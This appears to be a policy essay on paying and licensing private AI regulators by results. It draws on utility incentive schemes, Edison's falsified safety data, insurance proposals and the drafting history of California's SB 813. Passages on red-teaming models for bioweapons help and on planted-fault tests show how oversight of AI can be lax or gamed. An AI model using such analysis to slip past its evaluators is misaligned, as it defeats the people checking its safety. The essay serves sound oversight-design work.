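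Many public regulators use output incentives, which reward a company for good service and charge it for bad. The British energy regulator, Ofgem, calls its system RIIO, for "Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs".

### A price for each minute without power

In 1996 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted an output incentive for Southern California Edison, an electricity company. CPUC's *Interim Decision Regarding Southern California Edison Company's Distribution Performance-Based Ratemaking Mechanism* (1998) sets out the formula for power cuts, which has four parts:

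1. **Baseline:** The average customer should lose power for 59 minutes in 1997, and for two minutes less in each later year.
2. **Dead band:** Edison neither gains nor loses if the result is within six minutes of the baseline, which allows for some luck.
3. **Rate:** Outside the dead band, each minute is worth $1 million.
4. **Cap:** Edison can't gain or lose more than $18 million.

The commission applied the formula to a two-year average, which also reduces the effect of luck. For 1998 the baseline was 57 minutes, so the dead band ran from 51 to 63. These are some of the possible results:

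| Two-year average | Minutes outside the dead band | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 6 | Edison gains $6 million |
| 60 minutes | 0 | None |
| 70 minutes | 7 | Edison loses $7 million |
| 90 minutes | 27 | Edison loses $18 million, the maximum |

Edison's actual average was 60 minutes, so it neither gained nor lost. CPUC's *Electric System Reliability* shows that this result depended heavily on which power cuts counted. The rules excluded any event that added more than five minutes to the system-wide average, so Edison left out three storms. With them, the average would have been 78.5 minutes and the penalty $15.5 million.

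The exclusion is reasonable, since Edison doesn't control the wind and one storm could hide the benefit of years of better maintenance. But it also means that the worst power cuts don't affect what Edison earns under the formula. If an AI agency copied the rule, it would pay regulators for preventing ordinary incidents but not for preventing catastrophes.

### Recent payments in Britain

Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) gives results for Britain's 14 local electricity networks, owned by six groups, over the first two years of the current scheme (2023–24 and 2024–25). The figures are in 2020–21 prices.

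| Group | Power cuts | All incentives |
|---|---|---|
| UK Power Networks | −£6.3m | +£43.7m |
| SP Energy Networks | +£4.9m | +£17.7m |
| National Grid | −£14.0m | +£13.8m |
| SP Electricity North West | +£1.3m | +£11.6m |
| Scottish and Southern | −£18.0m | −£12.3m |
| Northern Powergrid | −£18.7m | −£17.1m |
| **Total** | **−£50.9m** | **+£57.4m** |

The companies lost £50.9 million for power cuts but still gained £57.4 million overall, mainly because they earned £58.1 million for how they manage their networks as system operators. An AI agency that paid for several outcomes would have to decide whether a regulator's good results on fraud could make up for bad results on weapons advice. California limited such offsetting in its separate customer satisfaction incentive, under which Edison lost its entire reward if any one of four areas of service scored too low.

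A company can be penalised without its service getting worse. Ofgem reports that most companies improved on both the number and the length of power cuts between the two years, and describes the targets as deliberately challenging. The figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments. The UK government says Ofgem has been reviewing whether the power-cut incentive is still fit for purpose.

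The record in water is more discouraging. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, returned more than £700 million to customers for companies' poor performance between 2020 and 2025. BBC's *Water firms told to cut customer bills over poor performance* reports that companies had to give refunds for the fourth year in a row and that, for the second year in a row, none achieved the top rating. The companies seem to have found it easier to keep paying than to fix the problems, though tougher targets could explain some of the poor results.

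### Seven years of false data at Edison

California also paid Edison for satisfying its customers and keeping its workers safe. Both incentives led to false data, as CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) describes.

An outside company surveyed customers by telephone. At first, if more than 67% of customers gave one of the top two answers, Edison earned $2 million for each percentage point above that level, up to $10 million a year. But Edison's staff influenced who took part. The planners who designed customers' connections supplied the telephone numbers, and an anonymous letter writer alleged in 2003 that managers had implicitly told planners to enter wrong numbers or those of friendly contacts. Meter readers chose which of their customers the survey company could call by pressing a button after a "meaningful or memorable"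 conversation.

Edison earned safety rewards if its rate of injuries and illnesses was more than a small margin below a baseline of 13.0 per 200,000 working hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine* reports that safety managers at Edison's San Onofre nuclear plant recorded workplace injuries as having happened at home, and pressed doctors to use adhesive strips instead of stitches. According to ISHN's *SoCal Edison admits award winning safety data was flawed*, Edison blamed most of the errors on its failure to set up a proper system for recording first aid, but accepted that the incentives might have discouraged reporting. The formula rewarded Edison for missing records whether the cause was fraud or carelessness.

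The false figures also affected later targets. The commission reset the injury baseline using the latest seven years of data, which lowered it to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003. If Edison had then started to report every injury, its record would have looked much worse and it might have had to pay a penalty.

The commission learned all of this from Edison. The company's internal auditors looked into a first anonymous letter and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. After a second letter, Edison hired outside lawyers, and it told the commission in March 2004, seven years after the scheme began.

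The total penalty was $146 million, according to CPUC (2008). Edison had to return $81 million to customers, give up $35 million in rewards it had requested, and pay a $30 million fine. Only the fine went beyond giving up the money. If all $116 million of the rest had depended on false data, cheating would have been profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above 79%. (This ignores interest, legal costs and damage to Edison's reputation.)

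In England, Southern Water misreported the performance of its sewage treatment works for years before its regulator penalised it in 2019.

Ofgem's current scheme avoids some of these problems. One incentive is based on how well companies resolve complaints, not how many they receive. Scottish and Southern's network in southern England logs any concern as a complaint and records the most complaints in the country, but it still met the target. The scheme attaches no payment to workers' safety, so National Grid lost no money when it trained its staff in safe behaviour and reports of near misses and good catches rose fivefold.

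### Rewards for keeping a reactor running

Several American states once offered electricity companies financial incentives tied to the performance of their nuclear plants. The federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), feared that these could make the plants less safe. In *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), it said that incentives should not encourage a company to run a plant that it ought to shut down for safety reasons. It also wanted incentive programmes to give equal weight to safety and production.

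Suppose a plant will earn a $5 million bonus if it runs for one more week, and an engineer reports a suspicious valve. If the company shuts the plant, it loses the whole bonus in return for a small reduction in a risk that nobody can observe. Giving safety and production equal weight in the formula would not solve the problem, because managers can measure the plant's output every day but not its risk of a meltdown.

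An AI agency would create the same conflict if it paid regulators for quick approvals. It might reasonably want speed, since a regulator can fail by being too strict, but a delay is usually easier to measure than the danger it avoids.

### What electricity networks have that AI regulators lack

Output incentives suit electricity networks for four reasons, and AI regulators share only some of them:

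| Condition | Electricity network | Private AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent outcomes | Edison had about 10,000 interruptions a year | Crashes and false statements are frequent, but catastrophes are not |
| One accountable firm | The company owns and repairs the wires | The client builds the product and the regulator oversees it |
| Metered exposure | The company knows who is connected and for how long | Cars have mileage, but chatbots and agents have no agreed unit |
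| Captive customers | Households can't change networks | Clients can move to another regulator |

Driverless cars meet the first and third conditions, so an agency could write a formula much like Edison's. In the earlier example of 50 million miles, a regulator overseeing cars that crash at the permitted rate would rarely have fewer than 60 injury crashes or more than 90. The agency could use 60 to 90 as the dead band, pay the regulator $200,000 for each crash below 60, and charge it $200,000 for each crash above 90, up to $5 million either way. A regulator with 45 crashes would gain $3 million, and one with 110 would lose $4 million.

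Part of a regulator's results-based pay would reward or punish the car companies' engineering, because the regulator isn't the only firm responsible for the results. Clients' freedom to leave also weakens the incentive. If stricter rules would earn a regulator $3 million but drive away four clients who each bring in $1 million of profit, it makes more money by staying lax.

### Bounties and withheld payments

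An agency could instead pay regulators according to whether they catch unsafe clients. *Both eyes open* models two ways of doing this and finds that the more obvious one fails.

In the model, a regulator is either careful or lax, and careful oversight costs one unit more. In the main example, a careful regulator detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. AI companies are racing to bring a product to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster. They can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave, so many learn to be safe only under a careful one.

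The first scheme pays a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Clients of a careful regulator behave safely for fear of being caught, so the regulator earns no bounties. That leaves it one unit worse off than a lax regulator, so it stops being careful and its clients become unsafe again.

The second scheme pays every regulator, but takes the money back if the government finds that a regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units and companies that adapt to their regulator, the results are:

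| | Careful regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withheld after a miss | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

The paper also simulates a market of 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Where society would want companies to be safer than they choose to be, bounties led regulators to stop investing in careful oversight. Under withheld payments, many regulators were careful, but not all. Companies sometimes came to behave safely whichever regulator they had, which let regulators relax until unsafe behaviour returned.

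The second scheme also works badly if companies stay unsafe whatever their regulator does. A careful regulator then keeps its payment only if it catches both competing companies, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Its average payment is 0.43 units, less than the one unit that careful oversight costs, so it loses money for having reckless clients.

Unlike a real market, the model assigns companies to regulators, so they can't shop for a lenient one. It also leaves out collusion, which the paper discusses as a danger. The paper warns that a reputation system can act as a bounty for finding violations. If an agency publicly ranked regulators by the number of violations they found, the regulator whose clients had stopped committing violations would come last.

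### How the government would learn of a miss

Withheld payments depend on the government discovering misses, and the model assumes that it always does. Suppose it finds only a share *m* of them. A lax regulator then keeps the payment *g* with probability 1 − *m*, so careful oversight is more profitable only if:

*g* − 1 > *g*(1 − *m*), which simplifies to *g* > 1 ÷ *m*

The payment has to be more than twice the extra cost of careful oversight if the government finds half of all misses, and more than ten times that cost if it finds one in ten. At the lower rate, if careful oversight costs an extra $5 million a year, the government would have to offer each regulator more than $50 million a year, which careful regulators would keep.

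*Both eyes open* accepts that the government would need to monitor AI companies independently. Repeat inspections would reveal some of the faults that regulators miss, and an agency could pay regulators when their findings match those of the repeat inspections, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors. Planted faults would work even better, because the agency would know about every planted fault a regulator missed and, unlike with bounties, a regulator could earn the payment even if all its real clients were safe.

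Other misses come to light only when somebody gets hurt, perhaps years later. The agency could hold each payment in a separate account for five years so that it could take the money back. This would help with a hiring tool that turns out to discriminate, but it would do little about a model that could help build a biological weapon, because the regulator might miss that danger without anyone ever finding out.

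### Limited liability

Payments also fail to deter catastrophes because a regulator can't lose more than it has. As in the earlier example, a regulator with $50 million at stake saves only $450,000 a year in expected losses by cutting the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%.

That saving is the same however much damage the catastrophe would do. The lower risk would be worth $9 million a year to society if the damage were $1 billion, and $900 million a year if it were $100 billion. Strict oversight that cost an extra $5 million a year would be worth the money in both cases, but the regulator would lose money by providing it.

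The regulator would need about $556 million at stake ($5 million ÷ 0.009) to make strict oversight financially worthwhile. An agency could require regulators to deposit that much, but few firms could afford it, and the threat to revoke a license would be less credible in a market with only one or two regulators. Even with the deposit, the regulator would have no financial reason to spend more than $5 million on the same reduction in risk, although society might gain $900 million from it.

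A bonus for each year without a catastrophe would also have to be about $556 million to offset the $5 million cost of strict regulation. A lax regulator would collect it in 99% of years and a strict one in 99.9%, so the government would pay a lax regulator almost as much as a strict one.

When harms are frequent, the payment for preventing each one can be much smaller. If strict oversight prevented 100 ordinary incidents a year, a payment of $50,000 for each would cover the same $5 million.

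### Making insurers set the price

Insurance could put a price on a risk before anything goes wrong. Weil (2026) proposes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would take over much of the private regulator's role by assessing each developer, setting its premium and requiring it to fix problems as a condition of cover.

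Suppose a developer must have $1 billion of insurance. If its yearly chance of causing that much damage is 1%, the insurer would have to charge $10 million a year to break even, before its own costs. At 0.1%, it would have to charge $1 million. The developer could therefore save $9 million a year by reducing its risk this much, starting with its next premium, even if no catastrophe ever happened. That is 20 times what the regulator with $50 million at stake would save from the same reduction.

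Weil, a law professor, argues that an insurer has more reason than a paid auditor to assess risk accurately, because it has to pay the claim if it is wrong. He gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894 and began with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He also thinks insurance would need less expertise from the government, which would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, while insurers judged which AI models were safe.

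One objection is that insurers have no more experience of AI catastrophes than a licensing agency does, so they can't tell from past claims whether a developer's risk is 1% or 0.1%. If they charged both kinds of developer the same premium, insurance would not reward developers for being safer.

Weil replies that insurers have often covered new risks. They insured satellite launches before there was a record of losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. For AI, they could base premiums on safety tests, the computing power used in training and how widely people use a model, and charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. His examples show that insurers will set prices without loss data, but they don't show that those prices were right.

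Competition might not correct a bad price for decades. An insurer that charged $2 million for cover that should cost $10 million would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a claim, and meanwhile it would take customers from more careful rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risk to gain market share and encouraging box-ticking. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's pressure on the developer outweighs this effect.

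Limited liability is a problem again in the worst catastrophes, where losses can far exceed the insurer's cover. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 16,000 times the $1 billion of cover in the example. He accepts that extreme risks would hardly affect premiums, and that an insurer would have no more at stake in them than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight. He also expects the precautions that reduce insured losses, such as better security and containment, to reduce the extreme risks. That seems likely for a model that breaks into computer systems, but it is less likely for biological weapons if most claims are about bad financial advice.

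Trout would aim compulsory insurance at catastrophes instead of routine harms, because customers already punish companies for ordinary product failures. (He works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the article.) He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, since they would all share the cost of a claim. A monopoly would also have no rivals to undercut. But the insurer would be assessing its own owners' risk, with no competitors' prices to show if it was charging them too little.

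## Whether licensing by results turns into accreditation of methods

A licensing agency must approve or reject a private regulator, whereas an insurer can price a danger that nobody has measured. If the agency can't see how the regulator affects the worst harms, it may approve the regulator based on methods rather than results. California's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs) began as a 2025 bill that would have let the state withdraw approval after a serious harm. The version the governor signed in September 2026 bases approval on expertise, methods and independence.

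### The argument for collapse

The argument that licensing by results will end up this way has five steps:

1. An agency needs evidence to grant, renew or revoke a licence, and the evidence has to survive a challenge in court.
2. For catastrophic harm, results supply almost none, since even 20 years without a catastrophe barely distinguish a strict regulator from a lax one.
3. The agency therefore judges what it can see, which is the regulator's staff, methods and independence.
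4. Regulators spend their money on whatever wins the licence, and avoid methods that officials might not recognise.
5. The licence then certifies that a regulator works in an approved way, whatever results its clients have. This is process accreditation.

If licensing by results turns into accreditation of methods, a regulatory market loses much of its appeal. Officials would still have to understand the technology to judge methods, and the licence would no longer hold regulators to a fixed level of quality. A regulator with excellent credentials could inspect carelessly, charge less than a careful rival, and stay in business.

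The premise about catastrophes is hard to dispute. An agency could reduce its need for evidence by putting the burden of proof on the regulator, so that a lack of evidence counts against the regulator. But good regulators would also have little evidence to show, so the agency would have to refuse to license anyone or go back to judging methods.

The third step is weak because, even if catastrophes supply no evidence, the agency can judge a regulator on more than its staff, methods and independence. It can count ordinary harms, and it can plant faults and see how many the regulator finds. A planted-fault test lets the regulator choose its method. A regulator that finds 36 of 40 faults passes whether it uses software, a jury or a panel of chemists.

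Testing applicants could select much better regulators than reviewing their paperwork. Suppose half of all applicants would find 90% of serious flaws and the other half would find 70%. A paperwork review might approve 90% of the better applicants and 70% of the worse ones, since the worse ones can also hire impressive people and write a good manual. Only 56% of the licensed regulators would then be the better kind, against 50% if the agency had licensed everybody. With the earlier test, which requires a regulator to find at least 33 of 40 planted faults, the figure would be nearly 95%. The approval rates for paperwork are invented, and a thorough review would do better. But with the test, the agency doesn't have to guess which qualifications make a good inspector.

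An agency can keep licensing by results from turning into accreditation of methods if it has the money and the legal power to run the necessary tests. A legislature may provide neither.

### Four texts of California's SB 813

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in March 2025. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the later texts, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed law. Read in order, they move from harm to credentials:

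| Text | What an organisation had to offer | Could it lose approval because of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A plan that ensures "acceptable mitigation of risk" | Yes, if a system it certified caused "a significant harm" |
| January 2026 | The same, with its own metrics and target levels | Yes, if a system it verified caused "a material harm" of the type it covered |
| June 2026 | Expertise in assessing whether AI systems "achieve demonstrable outcomes" | Harm was not a listed ground |
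| September 2026 (signed) | Ability to assess risks, expert staff, control of conflicts of interest, independence | Harm is not a listed ground |

Even the first text relied mostly on judging methods. The attorney general would have looked at an applicant's staff, plan and independence from the AI industry before approving it. Results would have mattered only after approval, through the clause on significant harm.

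That clause was a poor target because it had no measure of exposure, no threshold and no allowance for luck. If an organisation certified 200 products, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a significant harm, at least one would almost certainly do so during the organisation's three-year term. With only five such products, the chance would be 14%. Large organisations would have been open to revocation however good they were, and the attorney general would have had to choose which ones to punish.

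The January 2026 text came closest to setting outcome targets. It required each applicant to define an acceptable level of risk, propose measurable indicators and target levels, name the data behind them, and explain how it would check that the systems it verified kept meeting those levels. Limiting revocation to the type of harm the IVO covered was also an improvement, because a verifier of hiring software would not have lost its license over a cyberattack.

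But the applicants would have written their own targets, which would have given them a reason to propose low ones. Hadfield and Clark would have elected governments set the targets. A new state commission would have decided whether a plan was good enough, but the bill barred it from modifying plans.

The outcome standards in the June text applied to AI systems rather than to IVOs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that the commission would have written one set of standards for minimum compliance with state law and another for systems that went well beyond the minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". IVOs would also have had to be able to verify that a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose and to the people it affected. But an IVO that approved a system would no longer have risked its own status simply because the system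 later hurt someone.

Amendments in late August removed the commission, both sets of standards and the phrase "demonstrable outcomes". They also changed the subject of an audit from the AI system to the company's procedures. For a few days, the bill defined a covered audit as one that assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and the like. The signed law defines it as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

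The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria. It also lists six things the agency must consider when deciding whether to suspend an IVO: failure to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence. The agency might use the last of these against an IVO whose approved systems kept causing harm, but it would have to find fault with the IVO's conduct, and a record of harm alone might not be enough.

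### Why the text changed

The history of SB 813 fits the collapse argument, but measurement was only one of several reasons for the changes.

The biggest dispute in 2025 was about liability. The bill's first text would have protected anyone sued over injuries or damage caused by a certified AI system, unless the misconduct was intentional. Consumer lawyers and civil society groups objected that victims would lose their rights and developers would have less reason to be careful. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, first agreed to weaken the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption. A state that gives certified companies no legal protection has less need to punish a certifier when something goes wrong, which may partly explain why the harm clause was later removed.

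Some objections did concern measurement, in particular vague drafting and weak monitoring. The California Chamber of Commerce asked what "significant harm" meant and what objective criteria could replace "acceptable mitigation of risk". The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill did not explain how the attorney general would monitor the grounds for revocation, beyond reading the organisation's own audit and annual report. A clear definition of harm would have answered the complaint about drafting, but catastrophes would still have been too rare to use as a measure of results.

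The Chamber objected in 2026 that no seven commissioners could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, feared a patchwork of state rules. In 2025 it had argued that California should build on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It had also complained that the January version lacked clear incentives, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

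Industry groups had also asked for accreditation. In a letter opposing a related bill, AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations said AI auditors should be independent professionals with certified credentials, bound by clear standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this might explain why California had never enacted an AI audit requirement, despite many attempts. It saw the main obstacle as the lack of settled rules on who could audit, to what standard, and how to keep auditors honest. A legislature trying to remove that obstacle would write rules about credentials even if outcomes were easy to measure.

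McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then announced that they were rewriting their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to work together, with voluntary standards (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*). SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 passed. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) records a decision on 13 August to remove "contingency language", apparently this condition.

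In its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the removal of the commission and its standards. It still opposed the bill, partly because it considered AI auditing too immature for a state to start designating auditors. It also objected that applicants needed no minimum experience, record of comparable work or independent validation of their methods, which would make the bill weak even as accreditation.

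The Senate had passed the January version by 31 votes to 7, and it accepted the final version by 37 to 0. Objections to the liability shield and the new commission could explain most of what happened between the two votes, without any appeal to statistics.

### What other American measures check

Illinois's new law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Compliance includes following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly, pass the audit and still cause a catastrophe, and it might be much less safe than one that fell short of a very strict framework.

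The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would license IVOs. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that six members of the House of Representatives introduced it on 23 July 2026 and that it went to two committees. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable account, describes two checks. An IVO would judge whether a very large developer has a framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed, and another auditor would certify that the developer follows it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. Both checks therefore concern a developer's protocols, though judging whether those protocols are adequate requires a view about the real danger.

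The FRONTIER Act would leave the criteria for licensing IVOs to the Department of Commerce, so its text doesn't settle whether results would count towards a licence. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the advocacy group Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, supports the act and wants a market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". For catastrophic risk, Commerce would have almost no real-world outcomes to judge them by, but it could still make licences depend on how well verifiers detect known dangers.

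Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* has a better reply to the charge that this is all paperwork. It says IVOs would have to examine the models themselves with their own tools, and compares this to an independent crash test. The comparison is fair, and testing a model is more useful than reading a company's policy on testing. But a crash test scores only the car, and an agency that licenses testers also needs to know how often they pass a car that should fail.

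An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had the same basic design. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of a federal AI standards centre would have licensed and overseen the IVOs. The centre could have disciplined an IVO for breaking the act's requirements, which is different from disciplining it for harm its clients caused.

The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, involves auditors but no licence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards are published.

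Connecticut and Virginia are at an earlier stage. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five approved entities, which is enough to find out whether companies will use them but probably too few to compare their results usefully. In Virginia, a 2026 law ordered a study of whether the state should have IVOs and, if so, whether licensing them was feasible. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* required the report by 1 November, and the Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expected legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

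### Whether an expert panel's confidence is an outcome

Hadfield and Clark's hardest case is the biological-weapons requirement. A regulator would check compliance by red-teaming, in which testers posing as attackers try to get dangerous help from the model. A group of experts would then decide whether the regulator's method "warrants high confidence".

The requirement concerns an outcome, the risk to people, but the experts judge a method, and they could do so before the regulator had tested a single model. A road regulator with a strange method can overcome officials' doubts by showing that its clients have few crashes, but a biosecurity regulator has no such record to show.

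Hadfield and Clark could correctly answer that their definition of "outcome" includes principles, which always need someone's judgment. But officials applying a principle such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" would still look at accidents. The bioweapons panel has no attacks to look at, so it has to predict whether the red team would notice a dangerous model.

That prediction is still more useful than a check on qualifications, and it can be wrong in a way an agency can discover. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give dangerous help, and believes that the red team would find such help 95% of the time and never raises false alarms. If the red team finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1%. If its real detection rate is 70%, the chance is about 7%. The panel would be reassured in both cases, although the second risk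 is almost six times the first.

The agency could check the 95% figure by giving the red team 20 altered models, each hiding a harmless stand-in for weapons advice. A team with a true detection rate of 95% would find 14 or fewer of the stand-ins only about once in 3,000 tests, so a score of 14 would show that the panel had been overconfident. The agency would then be licensing the regulator on a measured result, though only from a test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

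### Whether accreditation predicts results

Process accreditation would matter less if accredited organisations reliably got better results. The evidence is not encouraging.

American hospitals can qualify for payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, through a private accreditor or through an inspection by a state agency. *Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared the two groups. Accredited hospitals did not have significantly lower death rates. They had somewhat fewer readmissions among medical patients, but not among surgical ones. This suggests that private accreditation adds little to what state inspection achieves, which is a problem for a scheme that would hand the work to private regulators. The study can't show that oversight is useless, because the other hospitals were inspected too.

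King and Lenox (2000) studied a weaker arrangement, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Members promised to follow codes of good environmental and safety practice, but they reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. They faced no outside inspection or serious penalty at the time, so they could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to meet its codes. A licensing agency could expel such members, but it would first have to detect that they were doing little.

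The Gujarat pollution auditors are a closer comparison, because they could lose their licences. They worked under strict process rules but still reported many false readings until researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them.

Process rules still help. They can exclude applicants who are incompetent or who belong to the company they would inspect. They can also require inspectors to keep records, without which a repeat inspection is of little use. But an agency that relies on process rules alone has little reason to expect good results.

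### Keeping results in the licence

The argument that licensing by results turns into accreditation of methods applies to catastrophes, but most of what a regulator oversees is less extreme. A regulator of driverless cars can be given a measurable limit on injury crashes, and a regulator of bank software can be given one on fraud. An agency could write those limits into the licence and use detection tests for the dangers it can't count. The risk is that a legislature thinking of biological weapons designs a single licence for every kind of AI, and drops the crash target along with the unworkable target for catastrophes.

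A defender of California's law could say that it is a first stage. A new IVO has no results, so the state has to judge its staff and methods first and can judge its results later. This is reasonable if the first stage collects the data that the second needs. The January 2026 text would have required IVOs to report the combined results of their assessments, the fixes they ordered and whether companies made them. The signed law instead requires an annual report on an IVO's methods, its funding and governance, and changes to its application. After five years of such reports, the state would know how each IVO works but not how many dangerous systems it had caught or missed. The signed law also dropped a provision for voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the standards worked.

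The Government Operations Agency may be able to fix some of this without a new law. The statute requires it to consider "at a minimum" whether an IVO meets the listed criteria, which include assessing the risks of an AI system. The agency could ask applicants to show they can do this on systems with planted faults, and could repeat the test before renewing an approval. It would have to pay for the tests, and it can't force anyone to take part, since the framework, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An IVO that did badly could leave the scheme, although the Transparency Coalition says AB 1405 will bar unregistered companies from auditing AI in California.

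A legislature that wants licences to depend on results later should set the date in the law. It could grant the first licence for two years based on staff and methods, then make renewal depend on detection scores and, where harms are frequent enough, on incident rates. Without a date, the first stage may become permanent, because organisations licensed for their staff and methods will have a strong incentive to oppose a test they might fail.
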